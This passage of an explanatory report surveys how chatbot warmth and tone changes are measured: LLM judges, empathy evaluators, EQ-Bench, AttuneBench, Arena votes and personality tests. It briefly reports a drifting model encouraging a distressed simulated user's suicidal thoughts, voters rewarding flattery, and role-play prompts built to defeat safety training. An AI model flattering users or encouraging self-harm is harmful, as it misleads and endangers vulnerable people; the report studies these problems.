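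Scores also vary with the wording of the judge's instructions. Shi and colleagues tried five prompts for scoring replies to mental-health questions with GPT-4o and kept the one whose scores agreed best with human ratings, at a weighted kappa of 0.76. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the prompt and to report its accuracy. Changing the judge's underlying model can also shift scores. If a developer scores the old chatbot with one judge and the new chatbot with another, the difference in scores could come from the chatbot or the judge.

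### Models trained to score empathy

Shi and colleagues also trained smaller models specifically to score empathy. They started with DeBERTa, a model that encodes text but doesn't write replies, and trained it on about 45,000 texts with empathy ratings, including conversations, single messages and short essays. One of their evaluators estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and converts these probabilities into a score from 0 to 1:

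score = (p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄) / 4

If the evaluator gives a reply a 10% chance of level 2, a 60% chance of level 3 and a 30% chance of level 4, the score is (0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.8. A second evaluator predicts the score directly. On texts held back from training, each evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the original ratings.

The researchers then tested whether the evaluators agreed with people about which of two replies was more empathetic. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a colder one of similar length and practical content, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral reply. In one case, a user moving house had packed all the forks and couldn't eat a takeaway. Both of the longer replies suggested chopsticks or borrowing from a neighbour. The empathetic one added "Don't be too hard on yourself", while the colder one began "These things happen to everyone."

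Participants rated single replies from 1 to 5 and never saw two replies to the same question. Each reply got three to five ratings, and the researchers used the median. The table shows how often each evaluator put a pair of replies in the same order as the human ratings:

| Evaluator | Empathetic or short neutral reply | Empathetic or colder reply of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 57% |
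| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 60% |
| Trained, five levels | 91% | 61% |
| Trained, direct score | 97% | 58% |
| SocioT warmth | 12% | 51% |

The near-perfect figures in the middle column are less impressive than they look because the empathetic reply was also much longer, so an evaluator that always chose the longer text would have done very well. SocioT did badly on the same pairs, which fits its tendency to score short texts higher. When the replies were about the same length, all the evaluators did much worse, and SocioT was close to chance.

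The human ratings may explain part of this drop. Medians of a few ratings on a five-point scale will often be close or equal, and Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements, so some of the "errors" may be pairs that people could barely tell apart. A phrase like "These things happen to everyone" could comfort one person and irritate another. Evaluators agreed with people more often on questions with a factual answer (65% to 75% of similar-length pairs) than on everyday questions (43% to 55%).

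*AEQ-Bench* (2026) similarly found that models judging speech agreed with people about the broad quality of spoken replies but were unreliable on finer points of vocal expression. Tone may well worsen only subtly between two versions of a chatbot, so a model's success with obvious examples is not enough evidence that it would detect the change.

### Emotional intelligence is not the same as warmth

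Many benchmarks that rank models by emotional intelligence can miss a loss of warmth because they test whether a model can interpret emotions, and a model could do that well and still write cold replies. The University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do* describes six AI systems that beat the human average on emotional intelligence tests designed for people. The tests involved choosing appropriate behaviour in emotionally charged situations, and the results don't show how warmly the same systems would talk to someone who was upset.

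*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) used 60 English-language questions in which models read a dialogue and predicted how intensely a character would feel various emotions. Across the models tested, scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, so MMLU scores could predict about 94% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores. Paech concluded that the two benchmarks may capture similar aspects of broad intelligence.

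EQ-Bench scores correlate with MMLU scores partly because the models tested ranged from weak to strong, and strong models tend to do better at almost everything. Two successive versions of one chatbot usually differ much less in general ability, so their EQ-Bench scores might not follow MMLU so closely. But EQ-Bench would still miss a loss of warmth, because the model only has to predict a character's emotions, not comfort anyone.

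EQ-Bench 3 moved from testing prediction to testing conversation. The model either takes part in a challenging role-play over several turns or analyses a situation, and an LLM judge grades its responses against a rubric. The judge also compares different models' responses to the same prompts, and software converts the wins and losses into an Elo rating. According to EQ-Bench, these comparisons use eight criteria, including demonstrated empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity and whether the model validated or challenged the person appropriately.

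The judge scores warmth separately from the eight criteria, rating a "friendly, kind, and approachable tone" from 0 to 10. The site displays this trait beside others, such as assertiveness, compliance and moralising, but none of them count towards the Elo score. A new version could therefore lose much of its friendliness and keep its place on the leaderboard if its insight and judgment held up. Anyone using EQ-Bench 3 to look for a tone regression should compare the Warm scores directly.

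Scoring warmth and compliance separately may also help testers spot sycophancy. The site defines compliance as willingness to follow instructions or agree with the user, so a tester might read the replies if both scores rise in a new version. But the same judge assigns both scores, and it could raise or lower them together if it confuses kindness with agreement.

### AttuneBench and what users wanted

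Both versions of EQ-Bench use invented situations, so nobody in them has real feelings or preferences. AttuneBench is meant to compare models' guesses with what real users felt. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* says that only the participant knows what they felt and what kind of response they wanted.

Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, recruited 11 adults in the United States, who held 200 conversations with language models. Before each one, the participant rated their mood and received a random topic from a list of 50, which ranged from hobbies and friends to money and politics. They then talked with one of eight models without knowing which it was, for at least five exchanges. Afterwards they went back through the conversation one turn at a time:

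1. They reviewed the points where their mood had shifted, choosing an emotion and its intensity.
2. They answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour. For each, they recorded both what the model did and what they would have preferred.
3. The model used these preferences to write a second reply, and the participant wrote an ideal reply of their own.
4. The participant compared the original reply, the second reply and their own, two at a time.

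The researchers then tested 11 models on these records. Each model went through the conversations without seeing later turns. At every turn it drafted a reply and predicted the participant's mood, yes-or-no answers, and ranking of the three existing replies. A separate LLM judge scored the drafts.

The 11 models' overall scores ranged only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100, but their strengths differed. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which reply a participant preferred, choosing correctly in 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But it was worst at predicting participants' answers about the behaviour they wanted. Mistral Large was best at that but among the worst at identifying emotions. Across conversations, accuracy on the two preference tasks was almost uncorrelated (about −0.1).

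On average, five of the 11 models disagreed with the participants' preferences more than they agreed when ranking the replies. Lubrano and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Three replies form three pairs, and tau is the number of pairs the model ordered as the participant did minus the number it reversed, divided by three. A perfect ranking scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and random rankings average 0. GPT-5.4 scored −0.135, Qwen 2.5 72B −0.127 and Grok 4 −0.125. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −0.030, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at −0.015, were close to the random average. A developer who used one of the three lowest-scoring models as a judge might reward the replies that users liked less.

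One possible reason is that participants had written one of the three replies themselves. People may favour their own words, and models may favour text that resembles their own. Lubrano and colleagues found that ten of the 11 models rated their own drafts above the participants' replies, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is right, the negative scores are partly due to this unusual feature of the test, and the same models might do better at comparing replies from two versions of a chatbot.

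The task is also hard for people. In a small pilot, three annotators tried to predict the participants' choices in seven of the conversations. Their accuracy ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 72%. Seven conversations are too few to show how well people do in general, but the pilot suggests that outside judges, human or machine, will often be wrong about what the user wanted.

The small number of participants limits all these results. Conversations with the same person tend to be similar, so 200 conversations with 11 people contain less information than 200 conversations with 200 people. Each participant held about 18 conversations on average. If conversations with the same person had a correlation of 0.1 on some measure, the effective sample size would be about 200 / (1 + 17 × 0.1), or 74. Uneven participation, which the researchers acknowledge, would reduce it further. They checked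 whether the rankings held for each participant separately, and Opus models led the preference task for seven of the 11.

Findings about groups of participants are weaker still. Models were much worse at tracking the emotions of people who reported a mental-health diagnosis, scoring 0.202 compared with 0.310 for the others. All 11 models showed this gap, but they used the same conversations, with just five people in one group and six in the other. Their agreement shows that these participants were harder to read, and a new sample might give a different result. The gap is worth testing in a larger study, because a judge with this weakness could miss a loss of warmth among some of the users most affected by it.

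The models' descriptions of what the chatbot had done matched the participants' 87% of the time in the first third of a conversation and 83% in the last third. The drop was small, but it suggests that the models become less reliable judges as conversations get longer. Coordination between user and chatbot, which is part of rapport, develops over many turns, so it would be hardest to judge in the long conversations where it matters most.

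### If only the warmth changed

Suppose a new version is identical to the old one except that it leaves out condolences, reassurance and friendly offers of help. It knows as much, understands emotions as well and gives the same practical advice. The scores would probably respond as follows:

| Score | Likely change | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of "sorry", "we" and contractions | Fall | Any change in style |
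| SocioT warmth | Unclear, because shorter replies may score higher | Length and topic |
| EPITOME emotional reactions | Fall | The judge's wording and biases |
| EPITOME explorations | Little or none | Number and depth of questions |
| First EQ-Bench | None | General ability |
| EQ-Bench 3 Elo | Small fall | Insight, social skill and tailoring |
| EQ-Bench 3 Warm trait | Fall | The judge's idea of friendliness |
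| AttuneBench predictions | None | Ability to read the user |
| AttuneBench draft score | Probably fall | General quality of the writing |

Most of AttuneBench's scores would stay the same if a new chatbot version wrote less warmly, because they measure how well a model understands a conversation. Only the draft score depends on what the model writes to the user. It varied the most between models, but it was only weakly related to the other scores and didn't count towards the overall result. When three of the models recorded their reasoning, their draft scores rose, but they became no better at predicting what participants preferred. A higher draft score may therefore mean better-looking replies without a better understanding of what the user wants.

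Shi and colleagues' experiments offer a partial check on these expectations. GPT-4o, Gemini and four trained evaluators scored three models before and after the models were trained to write more warmly. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the warmly trained version scored higher than both the original and a version trained to adapt its tone to the task. The same kinds of evaluator had often ranked pairs of similar-length replies incorrectly. Averaging over many replies can reveal a difference too small to judge reliably in a single pair, provided the judge's errors don't consistently favour one version.

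SocioT's average score also rose after warmth training in all three models, despite its poor results on single pairs. For Qwen3-8B, SocioT gave its highest score to the version with adaptive tone, although five of the other six evaluators rated that version as less empathetic than the original. A tester who relied on SocioT alone would have concluded that Qwen had become warmer.

A change in warmth can also be hard to detect when the starting score is near the top or bottom of the scale. On everyday questions, GPT-4o gave the original Qwen model 0.84 out of 1, and warmth training raised this by less than 0.02, which may be a ceiling effect. On questions with factual answers, the original Llama model scored only 0.21, so a colder version could not have scored much lower. Similarly, the funeral-bill question would be a poor test for loss of warmth in a chatbot that already answered it with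 only the number.

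## What do side-by-side preference votes reveal about tone?

A developer can collect pairwise preferences from people instead of scoring replies against a rubric. The best-known public collection belongs to Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. It had recorded more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025, according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025).

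A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer side by side under the names A and B. The visitor can vote for one of them, call a tie, say that both are bad, or continue the conversation before voting. The site then reveals which models they were. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings. Arena also discards conversations in which visitors try to make a model reveal its identity.

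Arena hides the models' names from voters, which avoids one problem with the #Keep4o posts, whose writers knew which model they had lost. A voter who misses GPT-4o can still prefer its manner, but can't vote for it out of loyalty unless they recognise it.

### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired comparisons. Each chatbot gets a strength, s, and the difference between two strengths gives the log-odds that one beats the other:

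log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s_A − s_B

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. The model can then predict contests that never took place. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, then A should beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

Arena reports the strengths on the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. For a lead of d points, the expected win rate is

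P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives odds of 10^0.25, or 1.78 to 1, which is a win rate of 64%. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary.

Ratings from side-by-side votes reflect anything that affects people's choices, including accuracy, length, layout and tone. Like any win rate, they don't show which of these decided the result.

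### Separating style from strength

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate style from the rest by adding a term to the model:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + w × z

Here z is the difference between the two replies on some feature of style, and w is the weight that voters seem to give it. Software estimates w and the strengths together from the votes, and each further feature gets its own term. Li and colleagues used length, headings, bold text and lists. They divided each difference by the total for both replies, so z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B). Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by only 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

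Length mattered most. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong preference for length. AI agents trained chatbots, people compared the results blind, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner.

### The sentiment-control study

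Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to tone in April 2025. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and assign the chatbot's replies one of five labels. They also counted emojis. The table shows how often replies with each label beat neutral and negative ones:

| Tone label | What the classifier looked for | Wins against neutral | Wins against negative |
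|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Enthusiastic, excited, very cheerful | 64% | 78% |
| Positive | Friendly, supportive, pleasant | 59% | 71% |
| Neutral | Calm, factual, little emotion | – | 64% |
| Negative | Slightly dismissive, mildly critical | 36% | – |
| Very negative | Strongly dismissive, angry, sarcastic | 54% | 65% |

Very negative replies beat neutral ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for harshness, with prompts such as "Roast me", and voted for the chatbot that complied. Very positive replies beat positive ones by a smaller margin, winning 55% of the time.

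When the researchers controlled for tone and emojis as well as length and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The weight on emojis was close to zero, so emojis did not seem to win votes by themselves.

Part of the apparent preference for cheerful replies was a preference for long or heavily formatted ones. When the model included only tone and emojis, the weights for "very positive" and "neutral" differed by 0.088. Adding length and formatting reduced the difference by more than a third, to 0.054. The win rates in the table are not adjusted for length or formatting.

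Chen and colleagues caution that their analysis is observational. They did not rewrite the same reply in five tones, so tone may be correlated with other qualities that voters care about, such as accuracy. For example, in one of the samples LMArena published with the study, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot, whose tone the classifier labelled negative, first tells the user there was no need to say Sally is a girl. It then answers seven, when the correct answer is one. Someone who voted against this reply might have disliked the remark or noticed the mistake.

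The labels also differ from warmth as defined here. The researchers told the classifier to ignore the user's messages, so it could not judge whether a tone suited the occasion. Under its definitions, the party-emoji reply to the woman with the funeral bill would probably count as very positive, and the reply offering condolences as positive at most. LMArena's own example of a very positive reply answers a question about an actor's dog and begins by calling it "very specific and delightful".

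Caoui found a similar preference in 241,768 Arena battles from 2024 and 2025, using a different statistical model and different labels. Voters tended to prefer positive replies to neutral ones, and strongly disliked negative or tentative ones. Positive replies rose from 12% of all replies in mid-2024 to 18% in mid-2025. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were more upbeat than their predecessors, while Anthropic's changed little.

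Chen and colleagues wrote that sentiment control would soon come to every category of the leaderboard. But the default ranking still doesn't seem to control for tone, so a warmer tone can raise a model's default rating. Huang and colleagues report that style control has been the default view since May 2025, and they describe the same four length and formatting features that Li and colleagues used. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers method changes from July 2025, has no entry about adding sentiment control as of late October 2026.

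### What a loss of warmth would cost

Suppose an update turns 30% of a chatbot's replies from very positive to neutral and changes nothing else. In the other 70% of conversations, voters have no reason to favour either version, so each should win half the time. In the changed 30%, the new version should win about 36% of the time, since very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Its overall win rate against the old version is

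0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.458

With a win rate of 45.8%, the new version would lose about 29 points on the Elo scale (400 × log₁₀(0.458 / 0.542) ≈ −29) without getting any answers wrong.

This estimate assumes the whole 64% is due to tone. If very positive replies also tended to be longer or more accurate, the real effect would be smaller. If tone alone produced a 55% win rate, the same update would lose only about 10 points. The estimate also assumes the changed replies answer typical Arena prompts. In conversations about a death, voters might care much more about warmth and much less about cheerfulness.

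How testers treat ties also affects the measured drop. Suppose 64% is the win rate among votes that picked a winner, and ties occur in half of the unchanged conversations and 30% of the changed ones. A tester who counts a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, would find a drop of about 20 points. A tester who discards ties would find a drop of about 37 points, because the changed conversations would make up a larger share of the remaining votes.

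Converting the win rate into a rating gap assumes that the Bradley-Terry model works for two versions of the same chatbot. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. In votes between versions of one model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the ratings implied, so the stronger version won more often than predicted. For example, the ratings gave a preview version of Yi-Large a 55% chance of beating the later release, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. If two versions were 29 points apart on the leaderboard, the weaker one might win only 44.3% of direct votes instead of the 45.8% that the ratings imply.

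A likely reason is that two very similar replies leave voters few differences to judge. A missing kind word hardly matters when one reply is about cooking and full of tables and the other is chatty and gets a fact wrong, but it matters more when the replies are otherwise the same. Versions of one model also tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Bakshi and colleagues got a multiplier of about 1.2 when they included ties, and a similar figure from a smaller set of votes on newer models. But the finding is a good reason to have people compare the old and new versions directly, rather than infer the difference from how each performs against other companies' models. Even then, reliably detecting a 29-point drop would take roughly a thousand votes.

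### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. The launch statement, which Willison reproduced, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". That version had reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta released a different model. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* describes the experimental version as a variation optimised for conversation.

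LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement reposted by Willison, it said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder (2025) reported that ranking but cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal. The 30-place drop from the experimental version may therefore overstate how much less people liked the released one.

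heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. LMArena changed its policy after the dispute, and by April 2026 the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limited the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said in an interview covered by The Decoder that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

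The case is good evidence that a developer can win votes by tuning how a chatbot talks, but weaker evidence about tone in particular. The experimental version fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and sentiment, but they adjusted for tone together with length, formatting and emojis. Also, no one outside Meta established that the two versions were equally accurate.

The votes were probably sincere. People who saw the experimental version's replies often preferred them, at least for one exchange. The ranking misled readers because they could not download the version that was ranked.

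Developers can get a similar result without training on votes. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names, and a company that tests several variants this way and launches the most popular one may be choosing partly by tone.

### Why raw and controlled ratings belong together

Style control is meant for people who want to know which chatbot gives the best answers regardless of presentation, but a tone regression is a change in presentation. If the model of the votes includes a term for tone, that term can account for all 29 points in the example above. The two versions would then get the same strength, so the controlled rating would show no loss.

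Without the control, the drop would appear, but a tester could not tell whether it came from tone or from worse answers. Comparing the two ratings helps:

| Raw rating of the new version | Rating with tone controlled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | Voters preferred the old tone |
| Falls | Falls by as much | The answers got worse |
| Stays the same | Falls | A more appealing tone hides worse answers |
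| Rises | Stays the same | The new tone won votes, through warmth or flattery |

These explanations depend on an accurate estimate of how much tone affects votes. If cheerful replies in the data also tend to be more accurate, controlling for tone will remove some of the credit for accuracy too.

Arena's default ratings control for length but not tone, and because warm replies are often longer, the ratings can hide a loss of warmth. Of the two original replies to the woman with the funeral bill, the flat one has 5 words and the kind one has 34. On Li and colleagues' measure, calculated with words instead of tokens, the difference is −0.74, which is very large. The rating model would attribute some of the flat reply's losses to its length, so a chatbot version that wrote many such replies would lose fewer points than it should.

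In RSI Arena, an NVIDIA-trained chatbot led the best agent-trained chatbot by 21 points on raw votes (1,182 to 1,161), but by only one point after controlling for length and formatting. Arena publishes its text ratings with and without style control, so anyone can make the same comparison for public models. To isolate the effect of tone, a developer would have to label the replies for tone and refit the rating model.

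### Short chats with strangers

Arena's votes measure the appeal of a single reply much better than they measure rapport. Conversations in Caoui's data averaged 1.31 turns, where a turn is one prompt and its replies. That is too short to test the coordination that regular users build with a chatbot.

Visitors can continue a conversation after voting, but the site brings in two new models and gives them the winning reply as context. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, according to LMArena (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later votes than in first ones, while Google's Gemini models did worse. The Gemini models declined less when the previous winning reply also came from a Gemini model. They may be better at continuing text written in their own style, or users may dislike a change of voice halfway through a chat.

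Arena later saw a related pattern after it began, in March 2026, turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. It started counting those votes in May. Models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage, which Arena treated as a bias and added a term to correct. This makes sense for ranking models, but if the advantage comes from users preferring a manner they have got used to, the correction removes an effect that researchers studying rapport would want to measure.

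Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that comes closer to normal use. People use a chat service with a model they chose themselves, and occasionally compare its next reply with one from a randomly selected competitor. Both replies continue the same conversation, and the models' names stay hidden until the user has decided. This tests whether people prefer their usual chatbot's manner to another's, although about 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer. Neither leaderboard collects repeated judgments of the same chatbot from the same person over several weeks.

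### Averaged tastes

A rating combines the preferences of everyone who votes. Suppose half of all voters choose the warm version of a chatbot 70% of the time and the other half choose the cool version 70% of the time. Each version wins 50% of the votes, so their ratings are equal. An update from the warm version to the cool one would look harmless even though it had made the chatbot worse for half its users. A low rate of ties might hint at the disagreement, since people who don't care about the difference would be more likely to call a tie.

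Voters often disagree, particularly about style. Caoui found that their tastes differed mainly over features such as readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. The public data for the 2025 votes identify users only within a session, so researchers can't follow one person's preferences from week to week.

Arena's visitors also aren't typical users. Caoui describes them as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters. Only about 4% of the English battles in the data were casual conversations. If an update removed warmth only from those conversations, and voters preferred the old tone in them at the same 64% rate, the new version would win 49.4% of votes overall. Its rating would fall by about 4 points, which few tests could distinguish from chance. A developer could avoid this problem by collecting votes on a separate set of personal or emotional prompts.

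### A reward for flattery

People may vote for positive replies partly because they like being flattered. Caoui's definition of positive sentiment includes phrases such as "insightful question", and LMArena's example of a very positive reply praises the user in its first sentence. Neither study separates warmth from flattery, so they can't show how much of the preference is for warmth.

Voters also judge a reply soon after reading it, before they know whether its advice was good. OpenAI's misleading A/B test of April 2025 relied on similarly immediate approval. The bereaved woman might vote for a reply that congratulated her on cutting off her brother, then regret her vote a month later.

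To test what happens when votes guide further training, Huang and colleagues gave each of ten AI agents the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. With ratings adjusted for style, eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to NVIDIA's. Changes in the ratings had no clear relationship with changes in benchmark scores (a correlation of −0.19), though ten chatbots are too few to rule one out. The chatbot with the largest rating gain also had its typical answer grow from 61 tokens to 508. Either the longer answers were more useful, or the adjustment for length did not remove all of their advantage.

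## Can personality and persona tests detect a changed character?

A chatbot's persona is the stable character it presents across conversations, and warmth is one part of it. People who call a persona inconsistent may mean that the chatbot answers the same question differently from day to day, that its manner changes during a long chat, or that an update has given it a new character. Only the last can be a tone regression, but testers and users can mistake the other two for one. For example, someone who leaves a months-old conversation and starts a new one after an update may blame the update for stiff replies, when the old version might have sounded just as stiff in a new chat.

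### Giving a model a personality questionnaire

Most personality tests for models come from human psychology. The Big Five framework describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In a common questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, people rate 44 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each trait has eight to ten statements, and its score is their average rating after reversing the ratings of statements that describe the trait's opposite. For example, "Tends to find fault with others" counts against agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth, so a rating of 2 becomes a 4. To test a chatbot, researchers put the statements into prompts and record the numbers it returns.

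These scores are useful only if one version gives much the same answers each time. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested this on 25 open models. The researchers asked the questions one at a time, kept the earlier answers in view, and repeated the test in 250 random orders. Reordering alone shifted the scores, even though they had set the models to reply with as little randomness as possible. Models with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) varied less than small ones, but their answers still had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

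Some plausible remedies for the variation did not help. Letting models reason before answering usually increased it. Rewriting the statements to suit chatbots, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much steadier results in *Do AI Personas Grow?*. They had eight models play 100 characters and gave each character the Big Five Inventory twice, with no event in between. Trait scores moved by only 0.025 to 0.080 points on average, depending on the model. That is less than the effect of changing a single answer by one point, which moves a trait score by at least 0.1.

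The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Tosato and colleagues measured the spread of answers to single questions, while Wang and colleagues measured changes in averages, where random errors partly cancel. Suppose each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of nine answers then has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √9 = 0.1, and two of these averages typically differ by about 0.11. Averaging could explain most of the gap between the results. The rest may come from the choice of models, the character descriptions, or the deliberate reshuffling. The reshuffling affected answers only when the model could see its earlier answers.

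A difference of 0.05 in agreeableness between two versions could easily be noise. Giving both versions the same set of question orders would at least prevent question order from creating a false difference.

Scores that are stable in an empty chat can still change with the situation. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave four models and two agent systems a different Big Five questionnaire, scored out of 60 per trait. Under neutral conditions, repeated scores barely varied. When the prompt placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a bar, some of its scores rose by more than 7 points. A questionnaire completed in an empty chat may therefore poorly predict how a chatbot treats someone who is planning a funeral.

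### Whether the answers predict behaviour

A chatbot could agree every time that it is kind and still write cold replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether chatbots' answers about themselves match their behaviour. Earlier studies had mostly found that they don't, but those studies used statements written for people. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times.

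The answers were very repeatable and fell into five broad traits. The same models then replied to 20 ordinary prompts, five times each. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies for the five traits, and LLM judges rated all 2,500. The table shows how closely the human ratings of the models correlated with the models' own answers and with the judges' ratings:

| Trait | Models' answers and human ratings | LLM judges and human ratings |
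|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

With only 25 models, each of these figures is uncertain, but the upper end of the confidence interval for the average of 0.09 is only 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low average, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more. Llama 4 Maverick's answers, for example, put it slightly below average for guardedness, while people rated its replies almost two standard deviations above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, but the models' answers about it hardly predicted how many words they wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

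Responsiveness, which includes adapting to users and engaging with them, is probably the closest of the five to warmth. The models' answers about it correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked answers only against an LLM judge might wrongly conclude that the questionnaire worked, although with a sample of 25, a gap this large could be due to chance.

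Other researchers have reached similar conclusions using different methods. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict their behaviour in tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned the questionnaire's statements into scenarios and found that 25 models' questionnaire answers still poorly predicted their choices in those scenarios.

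*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) questions whether the mismatch between questionnaire answers and behaviour comes from the models or the tests. Big Five traits are broad and have limited power to predict particular actions, and researchers usually run the questionnaire and the behavioural task in separate sessions. Contreras found that the mismatch persisted with items written for chatbots, which answers the objection about broad human traits. The separate sessions may explain the mismatch, but users' conversations also take place in other sessions, so a questionnaire that predicts behaviour only within its own session can't show how a new version will treat users.

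These studies compare different models, but a developer needs to know whether a change in one model's questionnaire answers goes with a change in its behaviour. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues. After the first questionnaire, they told each character about a life event, such as a divorce or a promotion, and had it write a reflection. Trait scores then moved by 0.10 to 0.24 points, well beyond the retest noise. These shifts had almost no relationship with changes in the characters' choices in ten scenarios, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.105. When both changed, they moved in the same direction 48% to 63% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The researchers changed the prompt and did not retrain the models, so a model update might produce different results. Even so, a developer would need to show that a questionnaire can detect a loss of warmth before using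 it for that purpose.

### Persona drift in long conversations

Persona drift is movement away from a model's usual character within one conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured it from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. They built their measure as follows:

1. They had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. In each role, it answered 240 questions under five differently worded instructions, which made 1,200 replies.
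2. They averaged the activations over the replies in which the model had taken on the role. This gave one long list of numbers, or vector, for each role. They did the same for replies the model wrote as its usual self.
3. They subtracted the average role vector from the usual one: v = a(usual) − a(roles). The result, v, is a direction that they call the Assistant Axis.
4. To place a new reply with average activations h, they calculated how far h lies along that direction, which is (h · v) / |v|. A high value means that the model is close to its usual assistant persona, and a low value means that it is closer to playing someone else.

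Lu and colleagues then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3). The models stayed close to their usual persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The "drift" depended more on the user's latest message than on a slow build-up. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability were among those followed by low values, so the woman with the funeral bill might get a reply from a shifted persona at the start of a conversation.

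A reply can have a low value without being cold. Llama's usual persona resembled traits such as "patient" and "supportive", while Gemma's resembled "calm" and "methodical", so the same movement could make Llama less warm and Gemma less orderly. A model that drifts can also become too close to the user and show too little judgment. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted steadily and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

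To track warmth from activations, a developer could use warm and cold replies to build a different axis, then check it against people's ratings. They would have to repeat the check for each new version, because retraining can change what a direction in the activations represents. Outsiders could not use this method on closed models such as those in ChatGPT, because they cannot see the activations.

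Lu and colleagues also limited drift by stopping the activations from falling below a typical level on the axis. This cut harmful replies to role-play prompts designed to defeat safety training by nearly 60%. Scores held up on four benchmarks, including EQ-Bench, but a steady EQ-Bench score doesn't show that the replies stayed warm. Emotional messages are among the main causes of drift, so the people who send them would be the first to notice if the restriction made replies stiffer.

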